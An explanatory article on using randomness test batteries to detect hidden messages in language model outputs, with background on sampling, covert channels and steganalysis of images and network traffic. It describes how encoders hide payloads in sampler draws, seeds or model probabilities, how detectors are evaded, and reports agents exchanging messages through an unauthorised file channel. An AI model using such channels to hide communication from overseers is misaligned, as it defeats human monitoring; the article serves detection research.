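# Randomness tests as detectors of hidden messages in AI model outputs

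## What is a hidden message in model output, and what does a randomness test check?

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, estimating how likely each possible next piece is and then picking one partly by chance. Someone who controls the picks can use them to hide a message. The text still reads normally, but a reader who has the code can recover the message from the choice of words. A randomness test checks statistically whether a sequence of numbers looks like the flips of a fair coin. Cryptographers use such tests to vet the random number generators that supply unpredictable numbers for encryption keys. Because a hidden message replaces chance in the model's picks, these tests are an obvious thing to try for detecting one.

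### How a language model picks its words

The pieces are tokens: words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. A temperature near zero puts nearly all the probability on the token with the highest logit, and a higher temperature flattens the distribution (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*). Many systems also discard the least likely tokens at this stage and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

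Suppose the text so far is "The car was" and only three tokens are possible: "red" with probability 0.5, "blue" with 0.3 and "green" with 0.2, all at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. Raising it to 2 changes them to 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263.

The sampler, the code that picks the token, then needs a source of randomness. In one common method, the inverse transform, the sampler lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that "red" covers 0 to 0.5, "blue" covers 0.5 to 0.8 and "green" covers the rest. It draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and returns the token whose stretch contains u, so a draw of 0.63 gives "blue".

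The Gumbel-max method produces the same probabilities in a different way. For every token, the sampler draws a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then returns the token with the highest total. The logarithms of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. If the three random numbers are 0.09, 1.03 and 0.51, the totals are −0.60, −0.17 and −1.10, and the sampler again returns "blue". Over many repetitions it returns "blue" 30 percent of the time, as with the inverse transform. According to *DiFR* (2025), most modern inference engines (the software that runs models for users) sample this way because it is faster on graphics processors. Rinberg and colleagues list Ollama and the HuggingFace library among the software that uses the inverse transform.

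In both methods the "random" numbers normally come from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Rukhin, Soto and colleagues, 2010) points out that the sequence is a deterministic function of the seed. Anyone who has saved the seed can therefore reproduce the whole sequence. In principle, the same model, prompt, settings and seed should also give the same tokens, though small rounding differences between runs sometimes change a token.

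### Covert channels, steganography, watermarks and coordination signals

A covert channel is a way of passing information through a medium that its overseer does not expect to carry it. The idea comes from work on operating system security. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a program that handles a customer's confidential data and might leak them to the program's owner. Even with files and messages blocked, the program could alternate between heavy and light use of the machine, and another program could read the pattern by measuring how fast the system ran. Lampson called paths like this, which are "not intended for information transfer at all", "covert channels". The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a covert channel as one that lets two cooperating parties pass information in violation of a system's security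 policy without exceeding their access rights.

Text from a model fits the general definition better than Lampson's original one because text is meant to carry information. The closest of Lampson's examples is the bill. The program's owner receives it legitimately, and the program could encode a few stolen bits in its figures.

Steganography hides a message inside ordinary-looking data so that nobody notices it, whereas encryption makes a message unreadable without hiding that it exists. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) introduces steganography through the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1984. Alice and Bob, in separate cells, want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every letter and stops the exchange at the first sign of anything odd, so they must hide their plans in letters that look ordinary.

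Older methods altered an existing text, for instance by swapping synonyms. With a language model, Alice can generate the letter from scratch and use the message to choose words. The hidden bits are the payload, and the procedure that turns them into text is the encoder. A crude encoder for the example above would write "red" for a 0 and "blue" for a 1. Either sentence looks ordinary. But honest output, meaning text from the same model with an unmodified sampler, has "green" a fifth of the time at such positions, and this encoder never writes it. The probability distribution of honest output is called the cover distribution. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) distinguishes detecting hidden messages from the more familiar task of telling machine text from human text, because both the encoded and the clean text may come from the same model.

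A watermark lets the holder of a secret key recognise a text as a particular model's output. In *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026), the provider changes how the model picks tokens so that the text correlates with the key, and a detector with the key looks for that correlation. Watermarking is technically close to steganography, and Rinberg and colleagues place the two on a spectrum, with a watermark carrying a single bit, "present" or "absent", and steganography amounting to many watermarks in a row. A watermark has to survive editing, and even the schemes with the highest throughput embed about one bit per block of text containing roughly 128 bits of randomness. Steganography assumes that the text arrives unchanged, and can carry almost as many bits as the text has bits of randomness.

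Watermarking and steganography also differ in purpose. A provider can announce openly that it watermarks its output and keep only the key secret, while a steganographer gains nothing from announcing a hidden message. Regulators encourage marking. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents a voluntary code to help providers meet the transparency duties of the EU's AI Act.

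A coordination signal is a cue that lets two or more AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) adjust their behaviour to each other. It may use steganography, but doesn't have to. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes collusion through statements that are each true and harmless, where only the sequence carries the signal. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some pairs of models could give ordinary wording a private meaning through repeated interaction, without agreeing on a code beforehand.

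Most of the interest in such channels in AI comes from two worries. The first is that an intruder who controls the servers could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by hiding them in ordinary answers, among daily traffic that Rinberg and colleagues estimate is often hundreds of gigabytes. The second is that agents could signal to each other without their overseers knowing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents the company had meant to keep apart exchanged messages by writing files into a shared software store. A test of the sampler's randomness would not have detected that channel, because it used files and directory names, but the incident showed that agents will use an unauthorised channel when they find one.

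### Three places for a signal, three levels of access

In generated text, a signal can sit in the sampler's draws, in the choice of the seed, or in the model's own probabilities.

An encoder can hide a message without changing the model by replacing the random numbers used to sample tokens with numbers that depend on the message. Some watermarks instead use numbers that depend on a key. For example, the Gumbel-max watermark in *TextSeal* (2026) picks each token from the model's original distribution, but computes the sampling noise from a secret key and the preceding tokens.

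A sender can also leave the sampler unchanged by choosing a seed that stands for the message and running the software as usual. A receiver who can work out which seed produced the text can then recover the message. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) describes a channel of this kind, in which every token comes from an unaltered distribution.

A signal in the model's probabilities comes from the model itself. Training may have taught it to prefer certain words when it holds certain information, and a sampler that works correctly then draws from a distribution that already contains the message. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) contrasts such training-time attacks with methods that act during generation and do not persist when the model moves to another deployment. The private meanings that Dineen and colleagues observed are also signals in the model's probabilities. No one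 retrained the models, but the sender's probabilities shifted with the secret and with the history in its prompt.

How much of this a checker can see depends on what the checker holds.

| Level of access | Who might have it | What the checker can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | A reader of published text | The text with other text |
| Text and model probabilities | Someone who can run the same model on the same prompt with the same settings | Each token with the probability the model gave it |
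| Text, probabilities and seed | An operator who records the seed of every answer | Each token with the one an honest sampler would have picked |

The second level requires the whole prompt and the temperature as well as a copy of the model. A checker who has to guess the prompt or the temperature will compute the wrong probabilities. The third level also requires trustworthy records. Rinberg and colleagues assume a log of inputs, outputs and seeds that nobody can alter without detection.

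### What a statistical test decides

A randomness test starts from the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that the sequence is random. The tester computes a single number from the data, called the test statistic. The p-value is how often a truly random source would produce a test statistic at least as extreme.

If a coin comes up heads in 62 of 100 flips, the p-value is the chance that a fair coin would land at least 12 heads away from 50, in either direction. That chance is about 2.1 percent, so the p-value is 0.021. It is often misread as the chance that the coin is fair, which also depends on how likely the coin was to be fair before the flips.

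The tester fixes a threshold in advance and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it. Rukhin and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.01 as the usual range in cryptography. The threshold sets the false-positive rate, which is the share of random sequences that the test flags. At a threshold of 0.01, the test should reject about one random sequence in a hundred. A result of 62 heads in 100 flips would pass.

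The opposite error is to accept a sequence that is not random. A test's power is the probability that it flags such a sequence. Suppose the coin comes up heads 60 percent of the time. With 100 flips and a threshold of 0.01, the test flags only results of 64 or more heads, or 36 or fewer, so it detects the bias about 24 percent of the time. With 1,000 flips, it detects the bias more than 99.9 percent of the time.

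However, a test's power depends on how a sequence departs from randomness. Rukhin and colleagues note that a sequence can be non-random in infinitely many ways, each with its own error rate. For example, a test that only counts heads will always pass a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails, even though its flips are predictable.

The size of a departure also has a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q it is

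D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Go back to the car, and count only whether the token is "red" or something else. Honest output splits evenly, 0.5 to 0.5. Let P be a clumsy encoder that writes "red" 60 percent of the time, and Q the honest distribution. Then

D(P‖Q) = 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029 bits

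This is the average evidence against honesty that each token gives a checker who knows both distributions, when the encoder is at work. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds that the encoder is at work. A hundred such tokens give about 2.9 bits, which multiplies the odds by seven or eight, and a thousand give 29 bits, which multiplies them by about half a billion. The figures are the same for the earlier coin, which is why tests of 100 flips usually missed its bias and tests of 1,000 almost never did.

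The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The encoder that writes only "red" or "blue" has a divergence of about 0.37 bits per token from honest output. In the other direction it is infinite, because a single "green" proves that this encoder did not write the text. Yan and colleagues put the cover distribution first in their definition of security, which goes back to Christian Cachin's 1998 work. If the divergence is zero, the two distributions are identical and no test can do better than guessing.

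### Why honest text fails a randomness test

Rukhin and colleagues use a fair coin as the benchmark for a random sequence of bits. Each bit is 0 or 1 with probability exactly one half, and no bit depends on any other. Honest text from a language model meets neither condition. Its tokens are far from equally likely, and each depends on the tokens before it. After "United", for example, the token "States" is close to certain. If a tester turned a model's answers into bits and ran a standard randomness test on them, the test would reject nearly all the answers given enough text, whether or not they contained a payload.

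The sequence of draws inside the sampler is the part of the process that should look random, but the text does not show it. Even a reader who knows the model's probabilities and the sampler's method can infer from "blue" only that the draw fell somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8.

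## How do the standard randomness test batteries work?

Any one test detects only some departures from randomness, so testers run a fixed collection of tests, called a test battery. Researchers designed the standard batteries to check random number generators. They take either a long string of bits, which should behave like fair coin flips, or a long list of numbers, which should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

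### From Knuth's tests to PractRand

In 1938, before the electronic computer, the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed four tests for tables of random digits, the simplest of which counted how often each digit appeared. Saarinen (2022) notes in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* that the US standard for cryptographic devices adopted essentially the same four tests in 1994 and dropped them in 2001.

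The computer scientist Donald Knuth described a larger set of tests in *The Art of Computer Programming* in 1969. In 1995 the mathematician George Marsaglia released Diehard, a ready-made program of 15 tests, but users could not change its settings or add tests. In 2000 NIST published a suite by Rukhin and colleagues for cryptographic use. It is usually called SP 800-22, after its document number, and its 2010 revision has 15 tests.

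TestU01, a software library that Pierre L'Ecuyer and Richard Simard published in 2007, includes several increasingly strict batteries of tests. Small Crush has 10 tests, Crush has 96 and BigCrush has 106. On a desktop computer of the time, Small Crush took about two minutes and BigCrush about four hours. PractRand, a later program by Chris Doty-Humphrey, repeats its tests each time the amount of data doubles, and testers often let it run into the terabytes. Longer runs can reveal more flaws because a flawed generator typically gives ordinary p-values up to some amount of data, after which they move very quickly towards 0 or 1.

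### How the individual tests work

Each test in SP 800-22 takes a string of n bits and returns one or more p-values. The examples below use a threshold of 0.01.

The frequency test checks whether ones and zeros are about equally common. The tester counts each one as +1 and each zero as −1, adds them up to get S, and computes

s = |S| / √n

For random bits, S/√n follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The p-value is the chance that a draw from this curve lands at least as far from zero as the observed S/√n. Rukhin and colleagues recommend testing at least 100 bits.

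Suppose 1,000 bits contain 540 ones and 460 zeros. The sum is 80, and dividing it by the square root of 1,000 (about 31.62) gives an s of about 2.53. The p-value is then about 0.011, so the sequence passes, but it would fail with 541 ones.

If the 1,000 bits alternate, 010101 and so on, the frequency test gives a p-value of 1, the best possible result. The runs test catches this pattern. A run is an unbroken stretch of equal bits, so 00111 contains two runs. If π is the share of ones, a random sequence of n bits should have about 2nπ(1−π) runs, which is 500 here. In the alternating sequence every bit is its own run, so there are 1,000 runs. This is about 32 standard deviations too many, and the p-value is below 10⁻²⁰⁰. The runs test also catches bits that change too rarely. Like the frequency test, it needs at least 100 bits.

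But a sequence that repeats 0011 passes both tests perfectly. Half its bits are ones, and 1,000 bits contain exactly 500 runs. The serial test catches it by counting longer patterns. The tester chooses a pattern length m, joins the end of the sequence to its beginning so that a pattern starts at every position, and counts how often each of the 2^m possible patterns occurs. If v stands for these counts, the statistic is

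ψ²_m = (2^m / n) Σ v² − n

This is zero when all patterns are equally common and grows as they become less even. Overlapping patterns share bits, so their counts are not independent and ψ²_m does not follow a standard distribution. The tester therefore uses the difference between ψ²_m and ψ²_(m−1), which does. In the repeated 0011, each of the four 2-bit patterns occurs 250 times, so ψ²₂ is 0. However, only four of the eight 3-bit patterns occur, and ψ²₃ is 1,000. The difference is 1,000, while for random bits it averages about 4. Longer patterns need more data. Rukhin and colleagues require m to be less than log₂ n − 2, which allows patterns of up to 7 bits in a sequence of 1,000 bits.

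The approximate entropy test compares the pattern counts for lengths m and m + 1 to measure how unpredictable the next bit is, given the m bits before it. For random bits, the result is close to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. For the sequence 0011 repeated, with m = 2, it is zero because any two bits in a row determine the next. This test needs somewhat more data than the serial test, with m below log₂ n − 5.

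Maurer's universal test checks whether the sequence could be compressed. The tester cuts it into blocks of L bits and uses the first part to fill a table of where each possible block last occurred. For every later block, the tester looks up how many blocks ago the same one appeared, takes the base-2 logarithm of that distance, and averages the results. Repetition shortens the distances and lowers the average. For random bits in 7-bit blocks, the average should be about 6.196. In an example by Rukhin and colleagues, about a million bits from a generator built on the hash function SHA-1 gave 6.194, for a p-value of 0.43. Every possible block has to recur many times, so the test needs at least 387,840 bits with 6-bit blocks and more than a billion with 16-bit blocks.

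The linear complexity test measures how short a linear feedback shift register could produce a sequence. This simple device makes each new bit by adding certain earlier bits and recording 1 if the sum is odd or 0 if it is even. The tester splits the sequence into blocks and uses the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm to find the shortest register that would reproduce each one. The 13 bits 1101011110001, for example, need a register of only 4 bits, because each bit from the fifth onwards comes from adding the bits three and four places before it in this way. A random 13-bit block needs a register of about 6.8 bits on average, and random blocks in general need one about half their length. Rukhin and colleagues recommend blocks of 500 to 5,000 bits and at least a million bits in total.

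A generator with a longer register can pass this test. *Quantum Random Number Generators* (Galvão, de Lima and colleagues, 2026) lists the Mersenne Twister, the default generator in Python's random module, among those based on feedback registers. Its internal state is 19,937 bits long, so the test can't detect it with blocks of only 5,000 bits. Crush and BigCrush reject it because their linear complexity tests examine more than 100,000 bits at once.

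Most of the other tests in SP 800-22 fit in a table, with descriptions based on NIST's *Guide to the Statistical Tests*.

| Test | What it looks for | Shortest recommended sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency within a block | Stretches with too many ones or zeros | 100 bits |
| Cumulative sums | A running total of +1s and −1s that drifts too far from zero | 100 bits |
| Longest run of ones | Blocks whose longest run is unusually long or short | 128 bits |
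| Fourier transform | Patterns that repeat at regular intervals | 1,000 bits |
| Matrix rank | Strings of bits that are sums of other strings | 38,912 bits |
| Overlapping template | Too many or too few runs of ones of a given length | 1,000,000 bits |
| Random excursions | A running total that visits certain values too often or too rarely | 1,000,000 bits |

The remaining two tests are the non-overlapping template test, which searches for a long list of short patterns one at a time, and a variant of the random excursions test.

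### From single sequences to a verdict on the generator

A test can wrongly pass or wrongly fail a single sequence, so NIST's procedure applies every test to many sequences from the same generator and then assesses the p-values in two ways.

The first is the share of sequences that pass. At a threshold of 0.01, about 99 percent of random sequences should pass each test, with some variation by chance. The procedure allows three standard deviations, so with m sequences and a threshold α the lowest acceptable share is

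1 − α − 3 √(α(1 − α) / m)

For 1,000 sequences this comes to about 0.981. The generator fails a test if fewer than 981 of the 1,000 sequences pass it.

The second check is whether the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the sequences are random. The tester divides that range into ten equal bins, counts the p-values in each, and tests whether the counts are too uneven. NIST sets the threshold for this check at 0.0001. The check catches generators that are too regular to be random. For example, a generator that always alternates 0 and 1 easily reaches the minimum of 981 passes on the frequency test, but all its p-values are 1, so they fall in the same bin.

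Short sequences can fail the second check even when the bits are random. For example, the frequency test on 128 bits gives a p-value of exactly 1 whenever there are 64 ones, which happens in about 7 percent of random sequences. *Emergence of Randomness in Temporally Aggregated Financial Tick Sequences* (2025), which applied the tests to records of financial trades, warns of this bias and adds a separate check for it. The procedure also gives a separate pass or fail result for each test. *Gain-Dependent Entropy Characterization of a Zener Avalanche Noise TRNG* (2026) points out that a random source has about a 14 percent chance of failing at least one of 15 independent tests at the 0.01 level.

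### What a pass certifies

A generator that passes a battery has shown none of the faults that the battery looks for in the amount of data tested. This is a much weaker property than being unpredictable. For example, the encryption standard AES turns a 128-bit block of data into another 128-bit block under a secret key. Encrypting the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with one key gives a stream of bits that passes the batteries, even though the 128-bit key determines the whole stream. Saarinen points out that standard cryptographic algorithms pass without any secret input, so the output would still pass if the key were public. Likewise, a sender who encrypts a message before hiding it starts with bits that look random.

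NIST used statistical tests when it chose AES from 15 candidate ciphers. *Randomness Testing of the Advanced Encryption Standard Candidate Algorithms* (Soto, 1999) reports tests on 135 data sets, nine for each cipher, with almost 29 billion bits in total. One kind of data set recorded how the encrypted output changed when a single bit of the key changed. In a good cipher, those changes should look random.

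One candidate, HPC, failed badly on these data. Maurer's test rejected 92 of 384 sequences, when a random source should have had no more than 9 rejections. The failure was consistent with a weakness cryptographers had already found. About 1 in 256 of HPC's keys had an equivalent, a different key that encrypts everything the same way. If changing one bit of a key produces an equivalent key, the output does not change, and the recorded difference is a block of zeros.

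The tests found a real flaw in HPC, but they could not separate the strong ciphers from the weak ones. Nine candidates showed no deviation from randomness, including Rijndael, which NIST later chose as AES, and Magenta, even though cryptographers had already published an attack on it. The results for the other five were inconclusive, though further simulations suggested that the deviations in two of them, Twofish and RC6, were due to chance.

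### Saarinen's criticism and NIST's revision

In 2022 the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen argued that SP 800-22 was obsolete and possibly harmful, and asked NIST to withdraw it. He objected mainly that the tests don't assess how a generator works or how hard its output is for an attacker to predict. Those are the questions that matter in cryptography, so passing the tests can give false confidence in an insecure system.

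Much of the evidence comes from SP 800-22, which describes nine "reference generators". Saarinen considers none of them fit for modern cryptography, yet many pass the tests. In one, each 512-bit output is the square of the previous output modulo a fixed prime, so anyone who sees one output can calculate the next. Another cubes the previous output and keeps the last 512 bits, so the last byte of each output reappears 16 outputs later, a repetition that Saarinen says the tests miss.

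The tests can also reject good physical sources of randomness, such as electronic noise, because the raw output is often slightly biased. Engineers correct for this by measuring how much randomness the source supplies and then concentrating it with a cryptographic function.

Saarinen recommends a different kind of evidence for each part of a generator. Cryptanalysts should try to break the algorithm, and testers should check the software by comparing its output with known correct answers. For a physical source, designers should supply a mathematical model of the noise and show that the device follows it. NIST's validation programmes had already moved to the SP 800-90 series of standards, which takes a similar approach.

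In April 2022, NIST decided to revise the document instead of withdrawing it (NIST, 2022). The revision is meant to clarify the suite's purpose, "in particular rejecting its use for assessing cryptographic random number generators". NIST also plans to improve the software and to consider both support for shorter sequences and how independent the tests are of one another.

More than four years later, the 2010 version is still current. NIST announced no draft replacement earlier in the summer of 2026, and its *News & Updates* lists none from late August to 2 December. Users have found errors in the existing version. Kowalska, Fogliano and Garcia Coello, of Crypta Labs, noticed that their quantum generator kept failing the overlapping template test. A generator that NIST had approved failed it too, and they traced the problem to a mistake in the test's probability calculations. *Testing the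 Tests* (2025), by Elias Riesinger and Jürgen Fuß, lists further imprecise constants, wrong worked examples and software bugs.

The practice that Saarinen criticised also continues. *Refracted Light Interaction in Turbulent Bubbling Water (RLITBW)* (2026) reports that a generator based on light passing through bubbling water passed the NIST suite on ten sequences of a million bits. *A chaotic flux cipher based on the random cubic family* (2026) reports passes on a single sequence of 6,480 bits. These include passes on Maurer's test, which needs at least about 60 times as many bits, and the linear complexity test, which needs a million. Those two results are almost no evidence of randomness, since the formulas behind the p-values hold only for long sequences.

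### What the batteries are still used for

Even SP 800-22 describes its tests only as a possible first step and warns that they cannot replace cryptanalysis. Saarinen concedes in talk slides that purely statistical testing is "perhaps useful" for generators with no security role, such as those in scientific simulations. No adversary is trying to predict a simulation's next number, so the main danger is a pattern that distorts the results. TestU01 and PractRand are mostly used to test generators for this kind of work.

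The tests can also find faults in hardware. Rukhin and colleagues note that electronic noise may contain regular waves that look random until a statistical test detects them. The 2026 study of Zener noise ran the NIST suite alongside the newer SP 800-90B assessment, which estimates how much randomness a source supplies. The runs test gave borderline results for some settings of the device. Because the SP 800-90B estimate was adequate, the study attributes the borderline results to how the device processed its raw bits, not to the noise itself.

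Looking for hidden messages is closer to this fault-finding than to certification. Saarinen objects to treating a pass as evidence of security, whereas a checker looking for a payload is interested in failures. A clear failure on enough data is good evidence that the bits are not fair coin flips. It is evidence of a hidden message only if the same kind of data would have passed without one.

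## Have randomness tests found hidden data in images and network traffic?

Randomness tests have found hidden data in images and network traffic, usually because the data looked too random. Ordinary images and traffic fail these tests, as does text with no hidden message, but an encrypted message looks like fair coin flips. Most detectors for these media therefore treat a pass as suspicious.

### The chi-square attack on images

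A digital image stores the brightness of each pixel as a number, usually from 0 to 255. Colour images have three such numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Changing a number's last binary digit, its least significant bit, changes the brightness by one step, which the eye cannot see. Many early steganography programs encrypted a message and wrote it over these last bits.

Overwriting the last bit can turn 100 into 101 or 101 into 100, but it cannot turn 101 into 102, because they differ in more than the last bit. The values therefore form fixed pairs, such as 0 and 1 or 2 and 3. In an ordinary image, one value in a pair is often noticeably more common than the other. An encrypted message contains about as many zeros as ones, so overwriting the last bits with it makes the two values in each pair almost equally common.

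The chi-square attack, which Andreas Westfeld and Andreas Pfitzmann presented in 1999, measures how even the pairs are. The checker counts the pixels with each value and computes

χ² = Σ (n − n*)² / n*

Here n is the count for the even value in a pair, n* is the average of the pair's two counts, and the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose 120 pixels have the value 100 and 80 have the value 101. The average is 100, so this pair contributes 20²/100, or 4. If the counts are 102 and 98, the pair contributes only 2²/100, or 0.04. A small total suggests that the image contains a message. The null hypothesis is that a message has evened out the pairs, so the test flags an image when the p-value is close to 1.

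The attack weakens when the message is short and scattered. If the message takes up half the pixels, chosen at random, only the counts within that half even out. Total counts of 120 and 80 then become about 110 and 90, and the pair contributes 1 to the test statistic. A checker who has never seen the original image cannot tell whether the counts were 110 and 90 from the start. A short message that fills one continuous stretch of the image is easier to find, because the checker can test that stretch alone.

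Westfeld (2003), in *Detecting Low Embedding Rates*, measured this weakness on ten versions of one colour image. The p-value was 100 percent when the message used every available bit, 69 percent when it used 95 percent of the bits, and less than 2 percent when it used 94 percent.

To fix this, Westfeld merged the three colour values of each pixel into a single number before counting. If the message uses a third of the bits, each merged number contains one message bit on average. A weighted sum worked best, giving p-values of 99.9 percent when the message used half the bits and 76 percent when it used a third. A plain sum gave 100 percent for every version of the image, including the one without a message, because merging values also evens out the counts in a clean image. The experiment used only one image, so it does not show how often the improved attack would flag clean images.

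Other researchers designed new tests, including RS analysis, which Binghamton University describes as a method for finding messages in randomly scattered pixels. Meanwhile, the designers of steganography programs tried to avoid the chi-square attack. When the last bit of a colour value doesn't match the message, a program called Hide randomly adds or subtracts 1 instead of overwriting the bit. A value of 101 can therefore become 102 as well as 100, and the counts in each pair do not even out. Westfeld still detected Hide because it left the image with unusually many colours only a step apart.

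An encoder can also avoid the attack by skipping certain groups of pixels so that the counts stay the same. Böhme and Westfeld, in *Exploiting Preserved Statistics for Steganalysis*, found that this made the message easier to detect. Their test for such encoders was more reliable than the chi-square attack on the same message hidden by overwriting the last bits of pixels scattered across the image.

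### NIST's tests on images

*Steganalysis Based on Statistical Properties of the Encrypted Messages* (Korzhik, Fedyanin and colleagues, 2017) applies the NIST suite to images. The checker extracts bits from an image exactly as the intended receiver would and runs the tests on them. The bits of an encrypted message should pass, while bits from a clean image will probably fail at least one test, so an image that passes counts as suspicious. The method does not need a statistical model of images, but the checker has to know how the message would be extracted, including any key that determines where the bits are.

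*Cipher Modification Against Steganalysis Based on NIST Tests* (Korzhik, Nguyen and Morales-Luna, 2019) gives detailed results for 1,000 greyscale images of 512 by 512 pixels. The researchers encrypted messages with AES and hid them with a method that puts more bits into pixels along the edges of objects, where changes are harder to see. They ran the tests on the images with and without messages. The table shows the share that passed eight of the 15 tests.

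| Test | Images with a message | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 99.5% | 49.2% |
| Frequency within a block | 98.7% | 19.1% |
| Runs | 98.8% | 21.0% |
| Approximate entropy | 98.2% | 19.0% |
| Maurer's universal test | 98.7% | 26.8% |
| Fourier transform | 99.1% | 70.1% |
| Matrix rank | 98.9% | 86.2% |
| Linear complexity | 98.8% | 94.3% |

Tests that count ones, runs and short patterns separated the two groups well. The linear complexity test hardly separated them, because a short feedback register could not normally have produced the bits in a photograph.

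The result also depended on how many tests an image had to pass before it counted as suspicious. When Korzhik and colleagues required all 15, they missed 41 percent of the images with messages and wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of the clean ones. Many of the misses probably came from the two random excursions tests, which only about 73 percent of the images with messages passed. Plain AES output did no better on those two tests. When the researchers required only 12 passes, they missed just 0.4 percent but flagged 14.2 percent of the clean images. A classifier trained on the results of all the tests did best. On 1,000 images not used in training, it missed 0.6 percent and wrongly flagged 3.5 percent.

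The method worked much less well against HUGO, a stronger program that chooses pixel changes that disturb the image as little as possible. In *Side Attacks on Stegosystems Executing Message Encryption Previous to Embedding*, Korzhik, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) measured error as the average of the rates of missed messages and false alarms, so guessing would give 50 percent. Counting passed tests gave 29 to 39 percent, depending on HUGO's settings, and a trained classifier gave 26 to 35 percent. Both results came from using the correct settings to extract the message.

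A likely reason is that HUGO computes each message bit from the last bits of several pixels. Combining values makes even a clean image look random, as Westfeld's plain sum showed, so the bits extracted from clean images probably pass more of the tests too.

The 2019 paper also found that a sender could remove the signal altogether by changing the statistics of the embedded data.

### China's firewall and traffic that looks random

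The Great Firewall, China's national internet filter, made the largest known use of this idea. Many tools for getting around censorship encrypt every byte they send, so that the filter has no recognisable pattern to look for. Most other encrypted traffic, including traffic to secure websites, uses a protocol called TLS, which starts with a partly readable exchange about settings. Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023) point out in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* that fully encrypted traffic is still distinctive because it looks random from the first byte.

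In slides on the same work, Wu and colleagues date the blocking from 6 November 2021 to 15 March 2023. The firewall examined only the first packet that a user's computer sent on each connection. It counted the ones in the packet and divided by the number of bytes. A byte has eight bits, so random data averages four ones per byte. The firewall let the packet through if the average was 3.4 or less, or 4.6 or more, and otherwise treated it as suspicious.

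This is essentially the frequency test with fixed limits, except that data fails if it looks random. For a packet of 50 random bytes, the limits are three standard deviations from the average, so only about three in a thousand would get through by chance. Longer random packets would get through even less often. Ordinary packets are usually well outside the suspicious range. For example, the opening TLS message from Chrome 105 averaged only 1.56 ones per byte.

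A packet in the suspicious range could still get through if it met any of four other conditions:

- Its first six bytes were printable characters, meaning the letters, digits and punctuation of plain English text.
- More than half its bytes were printable characters.
- It contained more than 20 printable characters in a row.
- It started like TLS or HTTP, the protocol for unencrypted web pages.

Wu and colleagues worked out these rules by sending test packets from servers in China to servers in the United States. In one experiment, each packet repeated one byte value 100 times. Of the 256 possible values, 40 triggered blocking, and all 40 had exactly four ones. The other 30 values with four ones did not trigger blocking, because they stood for printable characters. The firewall also let through a value with seven ones and a value with a single one when each was sent on its own, but it blocked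 a packet that alternated between them and so averaged four ones per byte.

To estimate how much ordinary traffic the rules would catch, the researchers applied them to 1.7 billion connections on the University of Colorado Boulder's network, without blocking anything. The rules would have blocked about 0.6 percent, or 9.7 million. The researchers treated nearly all of these as false positives because they expected little or no circumvention traffic on a university network. The data supported this assumption, since the most common six-byte opening accounted for 5 percent of the 9.7 million connections, and truly random openings would almost never repeat.

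The firewall itself probably blocked a smaller share of ordinary traffic, because it did not apply the rules everywhere. It checked only about 26 percent of connections to certain addresses, mostly at data centres that rent out servers and could host circumvention tools. In a scan of 5.5 million internet addresses, 98 percent were unaffected.

The rules were crude, but they worked at first because the tools were not designed to imitate ordinary traffic. Users in China reported blocked servers on the first day. Starting in January 2022, developers changed their tools so that the first packet met one of the conditions for getting through. These changes were reportedly still working in February 2023.

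### Entropy tests for timing channels

A sender can also hide a message in the delays between packets. Such a covert timing channel works much like Lampson's program that leaked data by varying how heavily it used a computer. Gianvecchio and Wang (2007), in *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, proposed two tests for these channels, both based on entropy, a measure of unpredictability. In a longer version, *An Entropy-Based Approach to Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, they tried them on four channels:

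- IPCTC sends a packet during a fixed interval for a 1 and no packet for a 0.
- TRCTC replays delays recorded from honest traffic, choosing a short one for a 0 and a long one for a 1.
- MBCTC fits a statistical model to honest traffic and uses the message to generate delays from the model.
- JitterBug is a device in a keyboard that delays keystrokes by up to 20 milliseconds to leak what the user types.

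The first test looks at how common each length of delay is. The checker uses a record of honest traffic to divide the possible delays into 65,536 bins, narrow where delays are common and wide where they are rare, so that each bin should receive an equal share of honest delays. The checker then sorts the new delays into these bins and calculates

H = − Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of delays in each bin. The more evenly the delays are spread, the higher the entropy. Samples of 2,000 delays can score at most about 11 bits. Honest traffic from SSH, a protocol for controlling remote computers, averaged 10.7. JitterBug's average was only 8.2, because its small shifts moved delays out of some bins and crowded them into others.

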